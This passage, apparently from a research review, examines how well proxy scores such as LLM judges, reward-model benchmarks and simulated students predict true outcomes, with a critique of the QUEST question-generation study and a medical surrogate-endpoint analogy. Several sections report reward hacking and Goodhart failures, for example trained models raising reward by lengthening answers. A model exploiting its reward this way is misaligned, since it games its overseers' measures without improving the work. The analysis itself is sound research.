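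The gap arises because most of the variation is between prompts: 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the second part is only 0.06. A judge that could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt could therefore have reached an overall correlation of 0.41.

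Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% under the labels. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers side by side in 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but the improvement is large. The improvement did not carry over to four answers when the judge compared every possible pair. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini as judge, pairwise comparison lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts. GPT-5 also did worse with pairwise comparison in a test on 40 prompts.

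Landesberg repeated the scoring with five judges on about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row. This matches the selection-gain formula, in which the within-prompt correlation equals the share of the possible gain that is achieved. Rescaling the scores to fit the labels better raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because a rescaling that preserves order can't change which answer scores highest.

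The quality labels are themselves proxies for what users want. Landesberg also trained no models, so the results apply directly only to best-of-n with a fixed judge.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with answers of known relative quality. The usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Developers use accuracy to choose a reward model, so accuracy is also a proxy for the quality of the model they train with that reward model.

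A reward model's benchmark score seems to be a good proxy for its performance in best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to find the one correct answer among four. They then had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The reward models' benchmark scores and average test results had a correlation of 0.87.

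Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results over nine tests, on which it had started at 54.1. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, high benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
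| Matched, mediocre benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on a different model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Matched, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A matched reward model starts from the same family as the model in training and is trained on similar prompts. The nine competent matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but training with them always gave results between 59.5 and 60.7. The five mismatched ones had benchmark scores from 65.6 to 72.9, but training with them gave only 54.5 to 58.5. The mismatched reward model that did best at best-of-16 was thus almost useless for training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

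The correlation between benchmark score and final result is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad reward models. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among plausible candidates the mismatched ones scored highest.

#### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a reward model gives three likely answers rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Even though it may rank them perfectly, the model being trained will barely change, because each answer's contribution to the update is proportional to how far its reward is from the average.

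The *reward variance* is the spread of rewards over the answers a model is likely to give to a prompt. The training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold. Best-of-n uses only the order in which the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

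To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a strong reward model's scores as the "true" reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixes of data. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

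These correlations are computed over six points, one of them constructed to be accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues caution that the sign for accuracy depends on which reward models are in the set. High variance is also not enough to ensure that the true reward improves. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most for every starting model, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the weaker reward models were optimised than when the true reward was optimised directly, and with the weaker models it sometimes fell.

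Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that some errors do little harm and others help. For example, a common but mediocre answer can absorb probability for a long time before training reaches the best answer, so scoring the mediocre one too low can speed up progress. Errors on answers that the starting model almost never gives have little effect over a limited training time. Gans's rare bad answer can still win, because an answer must be exponentially rarer for this guarantee to hold as training gets longer. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

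#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write an explanation before naming the better answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They then used each one to train a copy of the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average performance on outside tests collapsed under RRM-32B while it kept improving under Qwen3-14B.

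The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. In one example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A model trained by that judge could learn to add bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

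Lai and colleagues correlated judges' benchmark results with the performance of the models trained using those judges. For accuracy alone, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.38 on the three benchmarks. They rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted only if its explanation also matched a reference explanation. One weakness is that the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, prepared the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' explanations matched them.

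They also found a Goodhart failure in training the judge. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched explanations rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

Evidence on other benchmarks is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results from reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Scores on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variance in those results, while scores on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better trained models. Training with a small reward model also tended to raise the reward by making answers longer.

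The choice of coefficient can also make a benchmark look better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.92 between its ranking of reward models and their ranking in best-of-n, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The Spearman correlation between the same two rankings is only 0.26, and the reported values suggest that the comparison included just six reward models.

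### Noise and range restriction

Random measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items, and a developer can estimate it by measuring the same items twice and correlating the results. If the errors in score and outcome are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_M \times R_G}$$

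where R_M and R_G are the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between salience and exam gain is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and the exam gains, each from one short exam, have a reliability of 0.2. The developer will observe a correlation of 0.5 × √0.16, or 0.20, and may reject a useful score.

Averaging k independent measurements raises a reliability of R to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). Sixteen exams per question would raise the exam's reliability from 0.2 to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.40. To predict the gain from selection, the developer should correct only for noise in the outcome, because noise in the ratings leads to worse questions being selected, while noise in the exam doesn't make a question less useful to students. The ratings' reliability is also 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.5 × √0.8, or 0.45.

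Errors shared by the proxy and the outcome measure can make the correlation too high. If the same language model rates the questions and plays the student, a quirk that makes it rate a question highly might also make it learn more from that question than a person would. Repeating the measurements would not reveal this error.

*Range restriction* also lowers a correlation. If the sample's scores have a standard deviation u times that of the full population, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, then

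$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Halving the spread of the scores lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28. The spread of a five-point rating can easily shrink this much if a competent question writer gets mostly 4s and 5s. Both noise and a narrow range could affect the correlations of salience and information gain with exam benefit that Lee and colleagues measured.

A narrow range of proxy scores also makes the coefficient unstable. The judges that Lai and colleagues used for training all had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, and the correlation between accuracy and the trained models' performance was 0.37. Excluding one judge, RRM-32B, raises it to 0.81, as calculated from their published results. The correlation for the explanation-based measure changes less, from 0.95 to 0.90.

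Too wide a range of answers inflates the correlation. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the sample, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the similar answers. Developers should use a sample with the same range as the answers the proxy will score in use, rather than widen it just to get a higher correlation.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

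Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with *surrogate endpoints*, which are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. Trials that use them can be smaller and faster. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews the methods for deciding when the substitution is valid.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition in 1989. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. With Z for the treatment, it reads

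$$P(G \mid M, Z) = P(G \mid M)$$

For the question writer, Z records whether the model wrote a question before or after training. If the developer already knows that a question is rated 5, knowing which version wrote it should not improve the prediction of its exam gain. Salience fails this condition if 5-rated questions added two marks before training but add only half a mark after it. Filtering an existing pool by salience meets the condition because discarding low-rated questions doesn't change the ones that remain. Training may not meet it, because the model can find new ways to earn a 5.

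*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that data can satisfy Prentice's conditions without a causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, because the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. It also describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome but makes the outcome worse.

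Researchers therefore measure association at both the patient level and the trial level. Patient-level association shows whether patients with better surrogate values live longer. Trial-level association treats each randomised trial as a data point and shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence that ranks biological plausibility lowest, patient-level association next and trial-level association highest. The highest rank normally requires trials of the same class of treatment in the same disease. Malik and colleagues' results with mismatched reward models suggest a similar limit in machine learning, where evidence from one starting model may not apply to another.

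Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the true outcome is at least 0.85. A correlation of 0.87 across 17 training runs would fall well short, because its interval would start at about 0.67. Medicine does not consistently meet such standards either. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 US cancer-drug authorisations based on surrogates, 61% of which had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

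The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can go wrong. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats without having verified that this prevented deaths. CAST compared the drugs with a placebo. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The drugs therefore worked on the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, in these patients.

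The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). According to the Heart Rhythm Society's summary, arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, and the mechanism is unknown. Extra beats did correlate with death, but in patients whose beats had not been suppressed with these drugs. The trial does not show that suppressing extra beats is always harmful, and a later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, warns against extending the trial's results to patients with other heart conditions.

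### Auditing a proxy before training on it

A developer can start with the checks that take the least work and drop a score as soon as it fails one. An audit of a salience score could go as follows.

1. Fix the outcome and the use. The developer chooses the exam and decides whether salience will filter a dataset, pick the best of n questions or serve as a reward. For the last two, the within-prompt correlation matters more than the item-level one.

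2. Collect realistic candidates. The model that the developer intends to train should write several questions for each textbook section, with no deliberately bad ones added. The number of sections limits the precision. Landesberg's 5,000 prompts gave a margin of about ±0.03 on the within-prompt correlation, so 200 sections with similar data would give about ±0.16, which is enough to tell 0.4 from zero but not from 0.3.

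3. Measure the noise and the range. The developer rates some questions twice and repeats some exams to estimate both reliabilities, then records the spread of the ratings and the share of ties. If most questions on a section tie, a finer scale or side-by-side comparison may help, but the developer has to test the change with the same number of candidates as in actual use.

4. Compute the within-prompt correlation and recovery. In Landesberg's data, best-of-four selection became practically useful at a correlation of about 0.4. It is also worth correlating salience with simple features such as length. If salience follows length more closely than it follows exam gain, training may well produce longer questions instead of better ones.

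5. Test the highest scorers. The developer generates 4, 16 and then 64 questions per section and sets exams on the top-rated question each time. If the ratings keep rising and the marks don't, salience has failed under mild pressure, before any training. Reading the winners may show why.

6. Train small pilot models. Each should start from the same model and use the same algorithm as the planned run, with one pilot for each candidate score, at two or more strengths of optimisation. For filtering, a control model should train on an equal amount of randomly chosen data. The developer compares exam marks across the pilots, then applies Prentice's condition by checking whether questions with the same rating help as much after training as before.

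7. Set a stopping rule before the full run. The developer decides how far exam marks may fall behind the prediction before training stops, and sets aside money for exams along the way. The correlation can change as the model does, so the figures from the first five steps describe only the model that the developer started with.

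## Question generators trained on salience, information gain or exam benefit

Lee and colleagues built QUEST (Question Utility Estimation with Simulated Tests), a framework that estimates how much each question raises a simulated student's exam score. They used it to compare three question generators, one trained on questions with the top salience rating, one on questions with a positive estimate of information gain, and one on questions with a high estimated exam benefit. The generator trained on exam benefit did best in every subject. They conclude that training on the other two scores improved those scores without improving exam results, which would be a clear Goodhart failure, but their published figures support a narrower conclusion.

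### How QUEST values a question

The data come from introductory college textbooks in microbiology, chemistry, economics, sociology and US history, which OpenStax publishes under an open licence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, split the chapters into sections. Lee and colleagues used the review questions at the end of each chapter as the exam, and kept only chapters with 10 to 25 questions.

Language models fill four roles, all played by the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. A *generator* reads the chapter as far as the current section and writes one question about that section. An *answerer* answers it from general knowledge. A *learner* then takes the exam, and a *grader* marks each exam answer from 0 to 1, using the correct answer where the textbook has one. Lee and colleagues checked 100 of the answerer's answers by hand and found them all correct, though some were incomplete.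 Two of 250 marks from the grader were wrong.

The learner studies only the set of questions and answers, not the chapter, and it is told not to use outside knowledge. If the material doesn't cover an exam question, the learner must reply that it has not studied the topic.

The *utility* of a question q averages two effects on the exam score s. One is the gain from studying q alone instead of nothing, and the other is the loss from removing q from the full set Q:

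$$U(q) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s(\{q\}) - s(\varnothing)\big) + \big(s(Q) - s(Q \setminus \{q\})\big)\Big]$$

(Lee and colleagues' own notation gives the two terms as exam scores, not differences. The version here follows their description of the terms as gains.)

Both effects matter because questions overlap. Suppose studying one question alone raises the score from 0.05 to 0.25, but removing it from the full set lowers the score only from 0.60 to 0.56 because another question covers much of the same material. Its utility is the average of 0.20 and 0.04, or 0.12. Lee and colleagues kept questions with a utility above 0.1, which means more than two extra correct answers on a 20-question exam, and fine-tuned the generator on them. Estimating utilities for microbiology, the most expensive subject, took 10,456 calls to the model and cost 98 cents.

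The table shows average exam scores, in per cent, when the simulated learner studies questions from three generators.

| Generator | Microbiology | Chemistry | Economics | Sociology | US History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 62.0 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 60.9 | 23.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 68.1 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 63.4 | 18.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on utility | 75.6 | 45.7 | 58.2 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 55.1 |

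Training on utility raised the economics score by 18 points but the sociology and chemistry scores by only about 4, and in chemistry the larger untrained model did equally well. The strongest baseline, GPT-4o-mini prompted to reason before writing the question, averaged about 46.5%. The trained generator's average was 18.5% higher. The improvement over the baselines was statistically significant on average and in three of the five subjects.

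Lee and colleagues varied the utility threshold only in chemistry, where a stricter threshold led to higher exam scores. Developers would hope for this result from a good training target, but the target and the test scores both came from the simulated learner.

### Why salient questions can have little exam value

Lee and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between utility and five other measures, using questions generated for the training set.

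| Measure | Correlation with utility |
|---|---|
| Salience | 0.097 |
| Estimated information gain | −0.022 |
| Similarity in meaning to the closest exam question | 0.25 |
| Word overlap with the closest exam question | 0.04 |
| Cognitive depth, from recalling facts (1) to creating something new (6) | 0.12 |

The p-values reported for salience and information gain imply a sample of about 900 questions, so both correlations have a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. Salience therefore has a real but very small association with utility, and information gain has no detectable one. Noise and range restriction probably make both associations look somewhat weaker than they are.

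The wording of the salience scale suggests a further reason. An earlier research group developed salience to predict which questions a curious reader would want an article to answer. In the version Lee and colleagues print, a question gets a 5 if the article would feel incomplete without the answer, but only a 2 if the article has already answered it. An end-of-chapter exam mostly tests what the chapter has already explained, so a question that goes over an examinable point again can be useful for the exam and still get a low rating.

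The published examples fit this explanation. "What happens to the charge of an atom when it gains or loses electrons?" had high salience and low utility. The reverse was true of a request to name the twelve principles of green chemistry, an economics question about which combinations of labour and capital the textbook mentions for cleaning up a park, and a sociology question about why people forget where their old electronics end up. Three of the four ask for details that the book probably states outright. This reading is tentative, because Lee and colleagues looked for a pattern separating high-utility from low-utility questions and saw none.

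The examples also raise a doubt about utility. Any question whose answer repeats an examinable fact helps a learner who has no textbook a lot, but a student who has just read the chapter has already seen that fact and might learn more from a question about how two ideas fit together. In that case, QUEST would overvalue questions that repeat the text, and the low rating for the question about cleaning up a park might be the better guide to what that student needs.

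Lee and colleagues got their salience ratings from two models. The first, which the developers of the salience measure had fine-tuned for this task, could read only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), so they used GPT-4o-mini for longer inputs. Sections late in a chapter come with more preceding text, so GPT-4o-mini was more likely to supply their ratings. If the two models differ in strictness, some of the variation in salience reflects a question's position in the chapter.

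### The filtering experiment

To compare training targets, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on questions selected in three ways, then measured the new questions each resulting model wrote. The figures are averages over the five subjects.

| Questions kept for training | Exam score | Salience of new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility above 0.1 | 55% | 4.55 |
| Salience of 5 | 49% | 4.54 |
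| Estimated information gain above 0 | 45% | 4.47 |

Selecting on utility gave the highest exam score in all five subjects. If the simulated exam is the true outcome, this is good evidence that utility is a better training target than salience or information gain.

Lee and colleagues write that optimising for salience or information gain improves that score but not utility. For salience, neither claim is well supported. Questions from the salience-trained and utility-trained models had almost the same average salience, and the salience filter gave the highest salience in only two subjects. In one of them, US History, the scores were 4.68 and 4.65. Lee and colleagues don't report the salience of the untrained generator's questions, so readers can't tell whether training raised salience at all.

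Average salience had little room to rise. Ratings are whole numbers up to 5, so an average of 4.5 means that at least half the questions already scored 5. If the training pool was similar, the salience filter discarded at most half of it. For a normally distributed score, keeping the top half gives a selection intensity of 0.80. With a correlation of 0.097, the formula for selection gain predicts an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations in utility, which would be hard to notice. The experiment selected only weakly on a score that was already near its maximum, so it could hardly have shown what happens when a generator pushes salience much higher.

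The exam score did rise, averaging 49% with the salience-trained model, about 3.5 points more than with the untrained generator and 2.5 more than with the best prompt. Selecting for salience may not have caused the gain, because fine-tuning on any set of reasonable questions might have helped. The comparison of filters did not include a model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen questions, which would have separated the two effects.

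Lee and colleagues also don't report how many questions passed each filter. They note that stricter utility thresholds leave fewer examples, so the utility filter may well have produced a smaller training set than the salience filter. If so, utility led despite having less training data, which would make its lead more impressive. Readers can't check this without the counts, or tell whether the information-gain filter left more data or less.

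The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In an earlier abstract, Lee and colleagues reported an improvement of over 20% compared with strong baselines, including models fine-tuned on indirect scores. By the averages above, their model did a little over 20% better than the model trained on information gain, but only about 12% better than the one trained on salience. The 18.5% in the current version is relative to the best prompt, which scored lower than the salience-trained model.

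The salience-trained generator got better exam results than the untrained one, but it improved less than it could have with a better target. The experiment therefore did not produce the pattern that defines a Goodhart failure, but it does not show that salience is a safe target.

### An information-gain estimate that is often negative

Expected information gain, as an average over possible answers, can never be negative. The estimates that Lee and colleagues report often are.

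They gave a language model the article and the question, and computed the entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) of its prediction for the next token. They then added the first token of the correct answer, A₁, and computed the entropy again:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q) = H(X) - H(X \mid A_1)$$

Unlike expected information gain, this uses the one correct answer instead of averaging over possible answers, and a particular answer can leave someone less certain than before. The two entropies also describe different things, neither of them directly about what a student knows. The first is uncertainty about how the answer begins, and the second is uncertainty about which token follows that beginning.

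Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to an answer starting with "The" and 10% to "A". The entropy of the first word is 0.33, using natural logarithms. After "The", twenty nouns might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 3.00. The estimated information gain is −2.67, only because English sentences often start predictably and continue less predictably. A question whose answer starts with an unusual name and continues in a fixed phrase would get a high score even if readers learned nothing from it.

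Lee and colleagues used only the first token because they expected uncertainty to fall mostly at the start of an answer. That may be true of some short factual answers, but it seems doubtful for the "how" and "why" questions that make up much of their published sample, because the informative part of those answers comes later.

Training on this estimate also had only a limited effect on it. All the training questions had a positive estimate, but the resulting model's own questions averaged −0.17 in microbiology and −0.09 in chemistry. In microbiology, the utility-trained model got almost the same score, −0.18, without any selection for information gain. The score responded more in chemistry, where the salience-trained model averaged −0.22. The size of any improvement is unknown because there are no values for the untrained generator.

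The model trained on this estimate of expected information gain did about as well in the exam as the untrained generator. This is evidence against using this particular estimate as a training target, but it is very weak evidence about expected information gain as theory defines it.

### Simulated exam benefit is also a proxy

If the outcome is what students learn, then utility in QUEST is another proxy score. It is closer to the outcome than salience is because it involves a real exam, but a language model takes the exam instead of a student. The proxy's error is the difference between how much a question adds to the simulated score and how much it would add to a student's.

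Lee and colleagues used the same simulated learner, GPT-4o-mini, to select the training questions and to test the trained generators. If GPT-4o-mini handles answers written as lists well but tends to miss facts in the middle of a paragraph, questions that invite lists would get high utilities, and the generator would learn to ask them and score higher on the test as a result. The salience-trained and information-gain-trained models had no such advantage. This advantage could explain at least some of the six-point lead over the salience-trained model, but the data don't show how much.

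Lee and colleagues replaced the learner, GPT-4o-mini, with the larger GPT-4o and kept the untrained generator's questions and answers unchanged. The microbiology score rose from 62.0% to 71.0% and the economics score from 39.8% to 47.6%, but the sociology score fell from 60.9% to 56.4% and the chemistry score from 41.4% to 17.3%. They comment that a larger learner can change the scoring behaviour instead of raising scores uniformly.

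The drop of more than half in the chemistry score is odd, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o may have followed its instructions more strictly and replied more often that it had not studied the topic, while GPT-4o-mini may have used chemistry it already knew. If so, much of the original 41.4% did not come from the study questions. Counting how often each learner declined to answer would test this.

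Changing the learner changed the score by up to 24 points, while training on utility added between 4 and 18. The training gains may still be real, because scores can be lower overall with a different learner while the generators rank in the same order. But Lee and colleagues tested the larger learner only on the untrained generator's questions. Testing the utility-trained and salience-trained generators with a learner that wasn't used to select the data would show whether the utility-trained generator keeps its lead, and would need no human participants.

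The generator may also have learned what this textbook series tends to test. Of the five measures, similarity to an exam question had the highest correlation with utility, and generators trained on a single subject beat those trained on all five subjects together. Questions tailored to the exam help a student preparing for it, but they are less useful to one who wants to understand the subject. Lee and colleagues advise against using QUEST to judge the questions students ask in class.

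### What the human study measured

To test whether utility is meaningful to people, Lee and colleagues recruited eight volunteers with backgrounds in computer science at the University of Southern California. For each sample, a participant read a textbook section, three questions with their answers, and some exam problems. One question had high utility, one had high salience and one had high estimated information gain. After answering the exam problems, the participant rated and ranked the three questions. The researchers collected 107 samples.

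| Question selected for | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Interest (1 to 5) | Average rank (1 is best) | Correlation of score with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3.96 | 3.26 | 1.71 | 0.321 |
| Salience | 2.97 | 3.23 | 2.04 | −0.007 |
| Information gain | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.25 | −0.219 |

A full point on a five-point scale is a substantial difference and the best evidence that simulated utility captures something people recognise. But a correlation of 0.321 leaves about 90% of the variance in usefulness ratings unexplained.

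The participants were probably recognising how relevant the questions were to the exam problems in front of them. The study's interface showed the textbook section, the questions with their answers, and the exam problems side by side. In Lee and colleagues' screenshot, one of the study questions is why heat is an extensive property and temperature an intensive one. One of the exam problems is to classify five properties, including heat and temperature, as extensive or intensive. A participant would call that study question useful because it contains two of the five answers, but that judgement doesn't show whether the question would help a student a week later, with a different exam and no notes.

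The sampling also made salience look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues chose questions that scored highly on exactly one of the three measures, so a high-utility question could not also be in the top 20% for salience. As a result, salience and utility are negatively correlated in the sample, although they have a slight positive correlation across the whole pool. If utility predicts usefulness, salience will correlate less with usefulness in this sample than in the pool. The figure of −0.007 should not be taken as the correlation a developer would find among ordinary questions.

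The study did not measure exam gains. Participants were told that nobody would grade their answers, and no group took the exam without the questions. Lee and colleagues call the study a validation of the utility measure, not a comparison of generators, and say they do not claim that QUEST correctly simulates how a person learns.

### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

QUEST extends work by He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*. They found that a language model's judgements reproduced a couple of well-known results about effective teaching and correlated positively with those of human experts on new material. They recommended using such models as coarse evaluators to speed up the design of teaching materials, but not to replace studies with students.

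Later studies have compared simulated students with real ones more directly, and most found large differences. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics problems. At each turn, a language model predicted what the student would write next. When the real student made an error, models told only to act like a student made the same error in just 1% to 3% of cases. They also gave correct answers too often. Fine-tuning smaller models on real dialogues raised the share of errors matched to between 5% and 8%. Even a model given a summary of the student's behaviour in that same dialogue matched only 19% of the errors.

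QUEST's learner is a general model with instructions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reviews research reporting that strong general models consistently outperform average students unless guided to behave otherwise. A simulated learner that rarely makes students' mistakes can't reward a question for correcting them. If many chemistry students confuse mass with weight but the simulated learner never does, a question that clears up the confusion will have a utility of zero.

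But the test that Scarlatos and colleagues used is stricter than QUEST needs. Predicting a particular student's next mistake is very hard, and a simulator could fail at it but still identify which questions help students most on average. Some evidence suggests that group-level results can be better. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) lists a system whose simulated data correlated at 0.72 with real students' data. But *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found that six language models had limited ability at both the group and individual levels on a different task, predicting how high-school students would rate feedback on biology questions. Giving the models profiles of the learners improved their predictions for individuals, but more often than not did not make the group-level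 predictions more consistent.

Average scores can also hide problems for the students who most need help. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compared simulated results for a tutoring system with the experience of eight participants in a classroom pilot. The simulation overrated the tutoring mode, where a single average score concealed a problem for learners with less prior knowledge. It underrated the quiz questions, which all eight participants considered well aligned with the course. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of these errors, but because the errors ran in opposite directions, a developer could not correct them by discounting every simulated score by the same amount. QUEST has one fixed learner, so it would not reveal differences between students with more and less prior knowledge.

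Some newer simulators assume the result they are supposed to measure. *KT4EQG* (2026) generates personalised exercises and evaluates them with a *knowledge-tracing* model, which estimates from a student's record how likely the student is to answer questions on each skill correctly. After each generated question, the model updates the student's estimated knowledge as if the practice had succeeded. The exam score is the average probability of a correct answer. A confusing exercise and a clear one on the same skill would therefore produce the same gain, although a separate check tests whether each exercise is answerable. A generator trained on this score would learn to choose the right skill, which is useful, but it would not be rewarded for explaining anything well.

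*StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on the records of one real learner and scores it on how well it reproduces other records from the same person. It separately measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. A tutor in training needs a simulated student that can do this, but a simulator can do it without responding to guidance as the real learner would. *StudentSim* leaves the comparison of simulated and real responses to controlled studies with students.

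### Measuring the gain in people

*VizQStudio* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing simulation-guided questions on human learners. It describes a system that shows teachers how simulated students might reason about a multiple-choice question on reading charts, and the teachers then revise the question. In an online experiment, 38 people studied with ten questions written this way and 41 with questions from an established test. The first group gained an average of 0.74 marks and the second 0.63, on a test apparently out of 5. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was close to zero.

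The questions therefore seemed about as good as the established ones, but the study was too small to be sure. With these standard deviations, the margin of error on the difference in gains is about 0.7 marks, as large as either group's gain. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the simulation, because teachers revised each question about eight times and roughly half the revisions concerned the charts and the structure of the question.

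Chen and colleagues also asked the first group to pick the simulated line of reasoning closest to their own. Participants found one in 95% of cases, but their final test scores did not correlate significantly with either their ratings of how well it matched or how often they found no match. Some people had judged the bars by eye, a shortcut the simulated students rarely took. A simulation that looks convincing to learners may still be a poor predictor of how much they will learn.

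Real exam gains are still uncommon in this field. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported a later result for the learner or the task. They warn that an easily exploited simulator can reward a tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing, and they hold that claims about learning require real learners. Developers can test an adaptive teaching policy on the outcome itself. In a five-month high school trial described in the review, a system that adapted the difficulty of practice problems led to better marks in an unassisted final exam than a fixed sequence did.

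*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,383 students improved between two 27-question tests modelled on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Between the tests, students spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. The human and AI tutors saw the students' mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second, so they could not simply teach the answers.

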